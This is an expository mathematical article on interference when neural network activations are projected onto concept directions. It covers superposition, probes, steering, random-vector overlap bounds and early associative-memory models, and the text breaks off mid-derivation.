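# Random-direction projections and interference in neural network representations

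## What projecting an activation vector onto a direction measures

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of $d$ numbers, called an activation vector, which can be treated as a point in $d$-dimensional space. In a large language model, $d$ can be several thousand. Much interpretability research assumes that certain directions in this space represent properties of the input, or concepts, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject of this sentence is plural". Researchers estimate how strongly a concept is present by projecting the activation vector onto that concept's direction. However, networks appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a projection onto one also includes contributions from other active concepts. These unwanted contributions are called interference. Their size depends on the angles between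 the directions, and analyses usually start by treating the directions as if they were random.

Projecting an activation vector $h$ onto a direction $v$ means taking their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. If $v$ has length one, $v \cdot h$ is the length of the shadow that $h$ casts on the line through $v$, with a minus sign if the shadow points opposite to $v$. If both vectors have length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite. A neuron in the next layer also takes the dot product of the activation vector and its own weights before it applies a nonlinear function. This is one reason to expect concepts to be directions, since a later neuron can detect such a concept in one step.

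### The additive model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if every concept has a direction of its own and an input with several concepts produces the sum of their directions, each scaled by the concept's strength. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, add a term for whatever the sum misses:

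$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m + \xi$$

Here $m$ is the number of concepts, $f_j$ is the strength of concept $j$ on this input (zero if the concept is absent), $w_j$ is its unit-length concept direction, and $\xi$ is the residual, which may be noise or unmodelled structure.

The evidence for this picture is good but patchy. In the best-known early example, which uses word embeddings (vectors that represent single words), "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a more recent example from several publicly released chat models, in which a projection onto one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. Other concepts need more than one direction. For instance, days of the week and months of the year can lie on a circle in a plane.

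Now project $h$ onto any vector $v$. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so for someone interested in concept $i$ the result falls into three pieces:

$$v \cdot h = \underbrace{(v \cdot w_i)\, f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (v \cdot w_j)\, f_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{v \cdot \xi}_{\text{residual}}$$

If the additive model holds, this split is exact for any readout direction $v$. The obvious choice of $v$ is $w_i$, which makes the signal equal to $f_i$.

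Levine's illustration puts five concept directions in a plane as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$, so if concepts 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, projecting onto $w_1$ gives 1.31 instead of 1. Tilting the readout vector $v$ by 18 degrees to make it perpendicular to $w_2$, and lengthening it slightly to compensate, removes concept 2's effect on the reading of concept 1. But the tilt also brings $v$ closer to the neighbour on the other side, concept 5, whose overlap with the readout doubles to 0.62. When $m$ exceeds $d$, linear readings of $m$ concepts computed from $d$ numbers cannot all vary independently, so no choice of readouts can remove the interference for all concepts at once unless the concepts' strengths also depend on one another.

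### Superposition and sparsity

At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular in $d$ dimensions. A network that represents more than $d$ concepts must let some of their directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Because any number of overlapping directions can fit in a plane, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) requires more than overlap. Under its definition, each concept's direction must overlap at least one other, and some decoder must be able to recover every concept's strength from the activation vector to within a stated tolerance. Both conditions concern directions, not individual neurons. If two concepts lie along two neuron axes, rotating both directions by 45 degrees in the plane of those axes makes each neuron respond to both concepts, but the directions stay perpendicular and the concepts don't interfere.

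Sparsity makes superposition workable. Most sentences do not mention Martin Luther King, and most patches of an image do not contain a dog's head. An absent concept has $f_j = 0$ and adds no interference, so when $k$ concepts are active, a reading of one of them picks up interference from only $k-1$ others instead of $m-1$. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect in small networks trained to compress synthetic concepts into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five concepts, two dimensions and every concept usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important concepts and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over from these toy networks to real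 ones.

Sparsity also makes overlap alone a poor measure of damage. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the average interaction between two concepts as the product of three numbers: the overlap of their directions, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their strengths on those inputs. At equal strengths, two concepts with an overlap of 0.5 that are both active on one input in a thousand interact a tenth as much as two with an overlap of 0.05 that are both active on one input in ten.

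### Three directions in a plane

Three concepts in two dimensions are the smallest case that shows both how interference can vanish and how it can make the readings useless. The concepts have directions of length one, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is $\cos 120° = -\tfrac12$. Their strengths are never negative. To read a concept, we project the activation vector onto its direction and apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

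| Strengths of concepts 1, 2, 3 | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active concept, the interference is entirely negative, so the ReLU removes it and recovery is exact at any strength. With two, the ReLU output still identifies the right pair, but at half their true strength. With all three equally active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero. An empty input produces the same vector, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. The third row shows a milder form of the same failure, since adding an equal amount to all three strengths never changes $h$.

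The trained toy networks favour arrangements with negative overlaps because, when only one concept is active at a time, a ReLU sets negative interference to zero. The network can also remove small positive interference by subtracting a constant before the ReLU, but this shrinks the genuine signals too.

Shi and colleagues measure how much the ReLU contributes in an even smaller case, where two concepts lie on a single line and point in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each concept is present, at strength 1, with probability $p$, independently of the other. The ReLU readout errs only when both are present, which happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs. At $p = 0.01$, it accounts for about 99 percent of the variance of each concept. The best linear readout accounts for 50 percent at any $p$, because half of the variance of $h$ always comes from the other concept. A low score from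 a linear readout therefore does not prove that a concept is missing from the representation. Decoders that search jointly for the few active concepts can do even better in higher dimensions, but they also fail on a collision like the one at 120 degrees.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a readout direction $v$ fitted to labelled examples. In Levine's example, a sentence begins "The keys on the table", and the probe projects the activation vector at the last word onto $v$ and predicts a plural subject if the result exceeds a threshold. Fitting favours a large signal and small interference, so $v$ tilts away from whatever else varied in the examples, as the readout did in the pentagon. A probe can therefore predict well even if $v$ is a poor estimate of the concept direction. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct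 Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used probes that could distinguish useful reasoning states from useless ones. They nevertheless built the directions for their interventions from averages of those states, reasoning that a classifier's weights also cancel noise and need not point along the difference between the groups.

Averages have a weakness of their own. Steering, which means adding a vector to the activations in order to change a model's behaviour, usually takes that vector from a subtraction: the mean activation over examples that show the behaviour, minus the mean over examples that do not. Under the additive model, and leaving the residual aside, the result is

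$$\mu = \sum_j \left(\bar f_j^{\,+} - \bar f_j^{\,-}\right) w_j$$

where the bars are average strengths in the two sets. Any concept that happens to be commoner in one set gets mixed in. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $\mu$ divided by the total variance inside the two sets, and found that it correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked across six models and 38 datasets. They then built synthetic activations from the additive model, where the true direction is known. There the ratio tracked the alignment of $\mu$ with that direction very closely (a rank correlation of 0.91), the number of other active concepts only weakly, and the largest overlap between directions not at all. That points to contaminated estimates, more than crowded directions, as the thing that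 spoils steering vectors, although the evidence is correlational.

Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation vector changes its dot product with any other direction $u$ by $\alpha (u \cdot v)$, which gives a prediction of steering's side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about fifty behaviours each and had a separate model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect, but similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation. Where two behaviours affected each other significantly, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A dot product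 cannot produce that pattern because it is the same in either order. The prediction is exact at the layer where the vector is added, but the activations then pass through further layers that are not linear.

A direction that detects a concept well may not change it reliably. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, adding a concept's vector to activations on unrelated prompts moved that concept's reading as intended for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger of two models. But subtracting a parent concept's vector at high strength raised the readings of all concepts, including the parent's.

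Sparse autoencoders have a harder task because they must find the directions without labels. An autoencoder projects $h$ onto a large set of learned readout directions, adds a constant to each reading, and applies a ReLU or a similar threshold. It then reconstructs $h$ as a sum of learned concept directions weighted by the resulting values. It is trained to reconstruct $h$ accurately from few directions. The readings contain the same interference term as any other projection, but the interference can be asymmetric because the readout directions may differ from the directions used for reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams note that the readout for one concept may pick up a second concept even if the second concept's readout does not pick up the first. Levine leaves open whether the learned directions are ones the network uses or only a convenient set of coordinates.

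### Two meanings of "random direction"

The split holds for any directions. Randomness comes up in two ways that are easy to confuse but have nearly opposite effects on what a projection measures.

Sometimes researchers assume that the concept directions themselves are random, as if each $w_j$ had been drawn uniformly from all directions in the space. A researcher who knows $w_i$ and projects onto it gets all of $f_i$, plus about $1/\sqrt d$ of the strength of every other active concept, with random sign. Although $w_i$ is random relative to the other concept directions, the researcher chose it to read concept $i$, so the projection weights that concept roughly $\sqrt d$ times as heavily as any one of the others, or about 64 times when $d = 4{,}096$.

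Sometimes a researcher instead draws the readout direction at random. This direction overlaps every concept direction, including the one of interest, by about $1/\sqrt d$. At $d = 4{,}096$, each active concept of strength 1 therefore typically contributes about 0.016 to the reading.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a check of this kind from a search for directions that separate test prompts from ordinary user conversations. As a control, the study projected the same activations onto random unit vectors, in ten draws, at every layer of six models. It measured AUROC, the chance that a projection ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. Directions fitted to contrasting examples reached 0.7 or more, while the random ones stayed near 0.5. The narrow spread of the random results is more informative than their average,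 which had to be about 0.5 because a vector and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn and give reversed rankings. Random vectors were also weak steering directions in experiments by Ong and colleagues, where they changed scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant side effect.

Additional random projections can recover what a single one loses, and $d$ independent ones determine the activation vector completely. Keeping only $q$ random dimensions out of $d$ shrinks a vector's length to about $\sqrt{q/d}$ of the original. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) derives this scaling for the margins between hidden states, and its measurements at $d = 768$ agreed with the prediction to within two percentage points for every $q$ tried. By this rule, at $d = 768$, a single random dimension keeps less than 4 percent of the distance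 between two activation vectors, and 192 dimensions keep half. Every concept direction shrinks by the same factor on average, so distances between activation vectors stay roughly in proportion, even though none of the 192 numbers measures any particular concept.

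## Why random directions in high dimensions barely overlap

Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so we can assume the first one points along the first coordinate axis. The dot product is then $x_1$, the first coordinate of the second vector. A vector and its opposite are equally likely, so $x_1$ has mean 0. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages $1/d$. The dot product therefore has variance $1/d$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$.

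The shape of the distribution comes from slicing the sphere. The points with $x_1 = \rho$ form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, whose surface shrinks very fast as $\rho$ moves away from zero when there are many dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density:

$$g(\rho) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

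The gamma functions only make the total probability equal to 1. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every overlap between −1 and 1 is equally likely. In high dimensions $(1-\rho^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ is close to $e^{-d\rho^2/2}$, which is the bell curve with variance $1/d$. In the plots of Cai and colleagues, the rescaled angle between two random vectors already looks nearly Gaussian at $d = 5$. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) credits the Gaussian limit to Émile Borel. At $d = 4{,}096$ the standard deviation of the overlap is $1/64$, or about 0.016, and 95 percent of random pairs meet at an angle between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees.

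### A bound on rare large overlaps

The bell curve describes ordinary pairs well. But a million directions make about 500 billion pairs, and the worst of those depends on probabilities far below one in a billion, where a limit theorem promises nothing for any particular $d$. A tail bound, meaning an upper limit on the probability that a random quantity strays far from its mean, fills the gap. For two random unit vectors in any dimension,

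$$P(|\text{overlap}| \ge t) \le 2e^{-dt^2/2}$$

The proof is a Chernoff argument, the same device that *The Price of Almost Navigability* (2026) applies to caps of a sphere. It starts from Markov's inequality: a positive random quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applying this to $e^{\lambda x_1}$, for any positive number $\lambda$, gives

$$P(x_1 \ge t) \le e^{-\lambda t}\, E\!\left[e^{\lambda x_1}\right]$$

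Now expand the exponential in powers of $x_1$. The odd powers average to zero by symmetry. The even ones have the averages

$$E\!\left[x_1^{2j}\right] = \frac{1\cdot 3\cdot 5\cdots(2j-1)}{d(d+2)\cdots(d+2j-2)} \le \frac{1\cdot 3\cdot 5\cdots(2j-1)}{d^j}$$

and the right-hand side is the corresponding average for a Gaussian variable with variance $1/d$. So $E[e^{\lambda x_1}]$ is no larger than its Gaussian counterpart, $e^{\lambda^2/2d}$. Choosing $\lambda = dt$ makes the resulting bound as small as possible and turns it into $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Overlaps of $-t$ or less are just as likely as overlaps of $t$ or more, hence the factor of 2.

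The bound is somewhat loose. At $d = 4{,}096$, an overlap of 0.125 is eight standard deviations from zero, and its true probability is roughly 25 times smaller than the bound. Most of that factor comes from the Chernoff argument, which is loose even for a true Gaussian. The rest comes from the sphere, whose tails are a little thinner than a Gaussian's. *The Price of Almost Navigability* shows that, for an overlap of $a$ standard deviations, the thinner tails reduce the probability by a factor of at most about $e^{Ca^4/d}$ for some constant $C$, so the effect stays mild until $a$ approaches $d^{1/4}$.

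### The largest overlap among many directions

The largest absolute overlap between any two of a set of unit vectors is the set's coherence. To limit it for $m$ random directions we can use the union bound, the rule that the chance of any of several failures is at most the sum of their chances. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, each with a failure probability of at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$, so

$$P(\text{coherence} \ge t) \le m^2 e^{-dt^2/2}$$

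Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{4\ln m + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.125, eight times the typical overlap. So with 99 percent probability, none of the 500 billion pairs overlaps by more than this.

Solving for $m$ instead gives the number of random directions that will, with probability $1-\delta$, all stay within $t$ of perpendicular:

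$$m = \sqrt{\delta}\; e^{dt^2/4}$$

For a fixed tolerance $t$, each added dimension multiplies the count by the same factor. This exponential growth makes superposition seem to offer so much room. The table evaluates both formulas at 99 percent probability for three model widths listed in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025): 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Mistral models, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

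| Dimension $d$ | Typical overlap | Limit on coherence, a million directions | Directions with all overlaps below 0.1 | Directions with all overlaps below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.290 | none | 216 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 2,800 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 0.072 | 2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁵² |

The guaranteed number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$, but it is small until $d$ is in the thousands. For overlaps below 0.1, which means angles between about 84 and 96 degrees, the formula guarantees nothing at $d = 768$. At $d = 4{,}096$ it guarantees fewer directions than the 4,096 exactly perpendicular ones that already exist. The guaranteed number far exceeds $d$ only once $dt^2/4$ is well above $\ln d$. At $d = 12{,}288$ it is in the trillions.

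Some of the shortfall at small widths comes from drawing all the directions independently and requiring that no pair overlap by more than $t$. Adding directions one at a time, each chosen to avoid those already in the set, allows a larger set. Each direction in the set rules out two caps of the sphere, one around itself and one around its opposite, which together cover at most a fraction $2e^{-dt^2/2}$ of the surface. There is room for another direction until the caps cover the whole sphere, so a set of at least $\tfrac12 e^{dt^2/2}$ directions must exist. At $d = 4{,}096$ and $t = 0.1$, that is about 390 million directions, compared with 2,800 from independent drawing.

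For random directions, the union bound is close to the actual largest overlap. It doesn't require the overlaps to be independent. Cai and colleagues note that any two overlaps are independent but the whole collection is not: if $w_1$ nearly coincides with both $w_2$ and $w_3$, then $w_2$ and $w_3$ must nearly coincide too. They also derive the limiting distribution of the largest overlap. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the median is about 0.11 by their formula, not far below the 99 percent limit of 0.125. If $m$ grows like $e^{\beta d}$ for a fixed rate $\beta$, they show that the largest overlap approaches $\sqrt{1-e^{-4\beta}}$. For small $\beta$ this is about $2\sqrt\beta$, which matches the union bound.

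Random directions can overlap much more in low dimensions. A correlation coefficient is the dot product of two centred, unit-length lists of data, so the same formulas describe correlations that arise by chance. Cai and colleagues calculate that among 50 unrelated variables with 30 observations each, a correlation as high as 0.615 can appear by chance.

Coherence measures only the worst pair, and most directions never come that close to another. The blog post *how much superposition is there* instead averages each direction's largest overlap with any other. This average is 0.14 for about 16,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, and lower for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of directions, so the number of dimensions matters far more than the number of directions.

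### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on superposition often credit the exponential count to a result that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. Their lemma is about something else, the compression of data. As Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, recounts, they needed it for a theorem on extending functions from one space to another. Take any $N$ points in a space of any dimension, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The lemma provides a map $f$ into only $q$ dimensions, with $q$ proportional to $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, such that for every pair of points $x$ and $y$

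$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2 \le \|f(x)-f(y)\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|x-y\|^2$$

The original dimension does not appear in $q$ at all. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, show that it is enough to take

$$q \ge \frac{4\ln N}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

A random projection into about 11,800 dimensions can preserve the squared distances between a million points to within 10 percent, whether the points started in 20,000 dimensions or 20 million.

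Their proof uses the same two steps as the bound on coherence. The map projects every point onto a random $q$-dimensional subspace and rescales the result. To see how this changes the distance between two points, take their difference and scale it to length one. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace has the same effect on its length as projecting a random vector onto a fixed subspace, so we can instead keep the first $q$ coordinates of a random unit vector. If the original space has $d$ dimensions, the squares of these coordinates sum to $q/d$ on average, and a Chernoff argument shows that the sum differs from this by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2/N^2$. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of points, so by the union bound, the probability that any pair is distorted by more than this is at most $1 - 1/N$. A random subspace therefore works with probability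 at least $1/N$, which proves that a good one exists and can be found by drawing repeatedly.

Averaging many random projections gives a more reliable estimate of a vector's squared length than a single projection does, because the errors partly cancel. Let $x$ be a vector of length $L$ and $g$ a random vector whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared projection $(g\cdot x)^2$ has mean $L^2$, so it is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of squared length. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt2\,L^2$, and about 8 percent of the time it is below a hundredth of $L^2$ because $g$ is nearly perpendicular to $x$. The average of $q$ independent squared projections has the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/q}\,L^2$, which is about 10 percent of $L^2$ for 192 projections. *Sparse Random Matrices for Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) bases its proof of the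 lemma on this average, which up to a scale factor follows a chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussians).

The lemma gives a linear map that takes $m$ perpendicular unit vectors and their opposites from $m$ dimensions into $d$ dimensions while approximately preserving the distances between them. Freksen proves that such a map also preserves dot products between the unit vectors to within $\varepsilon$. The images of the $m$ vectors therefore have dot products no larger than $\varepsilon$ and lengths close to 1, so they are nearly perpendicular. Since $m$ can be exponential in $\varepsilon^2 d$, the exponential count follows from the lemma, as Levine says.

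The lemma guarantees far fewer directions than the direct argument from the tail bound, though. For a tolerance of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, the lemma gives about 60 with Dasgupta and Gupta's constants, while the direct argument gives about 28,000. Both figures are for the existence of a suitable set, not for the chance that a randomly drawn set is suitable. Luisto warns that results of this type tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, a range that includes many language models. The projection also roughly preserves angles, so two points whose directions had a cosine of 0.9 beforehand will have one close to 0.9 afterwards, and won't become perpendicular.

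### The least overlap that any arrangement can reach

Random directions are easy to analyse, but a trained network is free to arrange its directions better. The Welch bound limits how much better. For any $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $m > d$,

$$\text{coherence} \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

Shi and colleagues give a short proof. Write all the overlaps into an $m \times m$ table, with each vector's overlap with itself, which is 1, on the diagonal. As a matrix, this table has eigenvalues that sum to $m$. But the vectors live in $d$ dimensions, so at most $d$ of the eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ are equal, and then it is $m^2/d$. This is also the sum of the squares of all entries in the table. Subtracting the $m$ ones on the diagonal leaves

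$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \ge \frac{m(m-d)}{d}$$

Dividing by the number of off-diagonal entries, $m(m-1)$, gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The largest squared overlap must be at least the average, which gives the Welch bound.

Arrangements that reach the minimum total are tight frames. Their directions cover the space evenly, in the sense that the squared projections of any unit vector onto all $m$ directions add up to $m/d$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) explains that to reach the Welch bound, all the overlaps must also have the same absolute value, which makes the set an equiangular tight frame. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane qualify, since each pair overlaps by ½ in absolute value, which is the bound for $m = 3$ and $d = 2$. The regular pentagon is a tight frame but not an equiangular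 one. Its Welch bound is 0.61, while directions two corners apart overlap by 0.81 in absolute value.

Random directions have close to the smallest possible overlap on average, but their worst pair may overlap far more than necessary. Their mean squared overlap is $1/d$, and for a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum for any arrangement is only 0.4 percent lower. The typical overlap therefore can't be made noticeably smaller than 0.016. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap, is also about 0.016, while the largest overlap among random directions is usually about 0.11, some seven times higher.

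*how much superposition is there* concludes that there is "essentially nothing to gain" from careful placement at realistic sizes. It bases this on a count of the caps that each direction rules out, which it treats as an upper bound on how many directions fit. But the caps can overlap, so the count is only a lower bound. A much better arrangement is known in 4,096 dimensions. It starts with the 4,096 coordinate axes and a second set of perpendicular vectors whose entries are all $1/64$ or $-1/64$. Any vector from one set overlaps any vector from the other by exactly $1/64$ in absolute value. Mathematicians have extended this pattern to 2,049 sets of perpendicular vectors, which gives about 8.4 million directions with no overlap above 0.016.

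That kind of perfection cannot continue to exponentially many directions, and there the Welch bound is of little help, because it never rises above $1/\sqrt d$ however large $m$ becomes. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon takes over. In the form that *Paper 4 Quiz* (2008), a university course handout, states it, $m$ directions whose overlaps are all at most $\varepsilon$ need a dimension of at least

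$$d \ge c\,\frac{\ln m}{\varepsilon^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

for some constant $c$, provided $\varepsilon$ lies between $1/\sqrt m$ and ½. Turned around, $m$ is at most exponential in $d\varepsilon^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Random directions achieve an exponent of $d\varepsilon^2/4$, so even the cleverest arrangement can improve on their exponent by no more than a constant times $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

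### Small overlaps can still add up

These results concern pairs of directions, but an activation vector is a sum of many. If $k$ concepts are active with strengths of at most 1, the interference in any one reading is at most $k$ times the coherence, or $k-1$ times if the concept being read is active. Shi and colleagues use a bound of this kind to certify that a reading is accurate. At a coherence of 0.125, eight other active concepts could in principle produce as much interference as the signal. At the Welch bound in 4,096 dimensions, it would take about 64, and the bound can't guarantee accurate readings with more than about $\sqrt d$ active concepts. This worst case requires every contribution to have the same sign, but random directions give mixed signs, so much of the interference cancels.

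Making the overlaps smaller does not always remove the danger either. In any dimension $d$, the $d+1$ unit vectors pointing from the center of a regular simplex to its corners have pairwise overlaps of exactly $-1/d$. The three directions at 120 degrees are the case $d = 2$. In 4,096 dimensions there are 4,097 such vectors, and each pair is within about a seventieth of a degree of perpendicular, far closer than random directions usually come. If all 4,097 concepts are active at strength 1, each concept's reading is the sum of a signal of 1 and 4,096 contributions of $-1/4{,}096$, which is zero, the same as for an empty input.

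## Signal and interference in sums of random vectors, 1972 to 2018

Decades before anyone looked for concept directions in language models, researchers studying models of memory worked out how much of the interference between random directions cancels.

### Crosstalk in early memory models

In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described a memory that stores pairs of patterns in the connections between two groups of neurons. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, assumed that a neuron's inputs add linearly and that each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. To store a key $q$ with data $x$, the memory adds $x_i q_j$ to the connection from key neuron $j$ to data neuron $i$. Every pair uses the same connections, which Anderson, Silverstein and colleagues (1977), in *Distinctive Features, Categorical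 Perception, and Probability Learning*, list among the model's basic assumptions. After $k$ pairs with keys of length one, presenting the first key produces

$$x_1 + (q_2\cdot q_1)\,x_2 + \dots + (q_k\cdot q_1)\,x_k$$

The first term is the right answer, and the others are wrong answers, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the one presented. Kohonen (1972) called this unwanted part crosstalk and noted that it can have the same sign as the recorded data or the opposite one. Perpendicular keys produce no crosstalk. Kohonen (1973) described a way to get perfect recall under a weaker condition, that no key is a weighted sum of the others. Either condition can hold only if there are no more pairs than dimensions.

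John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns of 1s and −1s in the connections within a single group of neurons. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* describes how it retrieves them by settling into states of low energy. In *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) also explain retrieval as noise discrimination. Suppose the network has $d$ neurons and $k$ random stored patterns, and is in one of those patterns. On a suitable scale, each neuron's input is the correct value, 1 or −1, plus crosstalk from the other patterns with variance of about $(k-1)/d$. The neuron takes the sign of the total, so it errs only if the crosstalk has the opposite sign to the correct value and is larger in size. With 1,000 neurons and 100 patterns this happens to about 0.07 percent of neurons, and with 200 patterns to about 1.2 percent. Each error then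 changes the inputs of the other neurons, so recall can break down more abruptly than these one-step figures suggest.

### Many items in one vector

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, store everything in a single vector instead of a matrix of connections. Each symbol has its own random vector, and the sum of several symbols' vectors represents the set of those symbols. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes about ten related models. The field's two names are vector symbolic architectures, from Ross Gayler (2003), and hyperdimensional computing, from Pentti Kanerva (2009).

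A plain sum records which symbols are present but not how they are arranged. Karlgren and Kanerva (2019), in *High-dimensional distributed semantic spaces for utterances*, point out that adding the vectors for the letters m, a and p gives the same result for "map", "amp" and "pam". The models therefore have a second operation, binding, which usually combines two vectors into one that resembles neither. Plate's version, circular convolution, compresses the $d^2$ products of the two vectors' entries into $d$ sums. The simplest version uses vectors of 1s and −1s and multiplies them entry by entry. Multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so a key $x$ recovers its value $a$ from a sum of three bound pairs:

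$$x\odot(x\odot a + y\odot b + z\odot c) = a + x\odot y\odot b + x\odot z\odot c$$

The last two terms do not resemble any symbol in use and behave like two new random vectors. Reading a stored structure, however complex, means finding one known random vector in a sum of random vectors.

### The ratio of signal to interference

Add $k$ random unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ in $d$ dimensions and project the sum $h$ onto the first:

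$$w_1\cdot h = 1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} w_1\cdot w_j$$

The signal is exactly 1. The interference is a sum of $k-1$ overlaps, each with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so its mean is 0 as well. To find its variance, square the sum and take the average. The square contains $k-1$ squared overlaps, which average $1/d$ each, and many cross products such as $(w_1\cdot w_2)(w_1\cdot w_3)$. A cross product averages zero: hold $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixed, and $w_3$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Only the squared overlaps remain, so

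$$\text{variance of the interference} = \frac{k-1}{d}$$

The ratio of signal power to interference power, where power means the average square, is $d/(k-1)$, or about $d/k$. For an item not in the sum, the reading has no signal and its variance is $k/d$.

Interference grows as $\sqrt k$ rather than $k$ because the cross products vanish on average. If every overlap had the same sign, all of the roughly $k^2$ cross products would be positive. With independent signs, the running total behaves like a random walk, which after $k$ steps is typically about $\sqrt k$ steps from its start. In 4,096 dimensions, 64 interfering items with overlaps of $1/64$ could match the signal in the worst case, but with random signs their interference is typically $1/8$ of the signal.

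Karlgren and Kanerva express the same ratio through angles. A sum of 100 nearly perpendicular unit vectors has length of about 10, so its cosine with each of them is about 0.1. In 1,000 dimensions this is 3.2 times the typical cosine between unrelated vectors, and in 2,000 dimensions 4.5 times. (Karlgren and Kanerva put the second figure at five to six, slightly more than the formula gives.)

### The chance of retrieving the right item

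Whether a ratio of 20 is enough depends on how many wrong items compete with the right one. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) calculated the probability of a correct retrieval. In one of the memories they analysed, a network receives a sequence of $k$ symbols from an alphabet of $m$. Before adding each new symbol's vector, the network shuffles the entries of the running sum in a fixed way, so a symbol's position determines how many times its vector has been shuffled. To read a position, the decoder undoes that number of shuffles, projects the result onto all $m$ symbol vectors, and picks the symbol with the largest reading.

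The right symbol's reading has mean 1, the wrong ones have mean 0, and for large $k$ all have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Measured in standard deviations, the right symbol therefore leads by $s = \sqrt{d/k}$ on average, and the probability of picking it is

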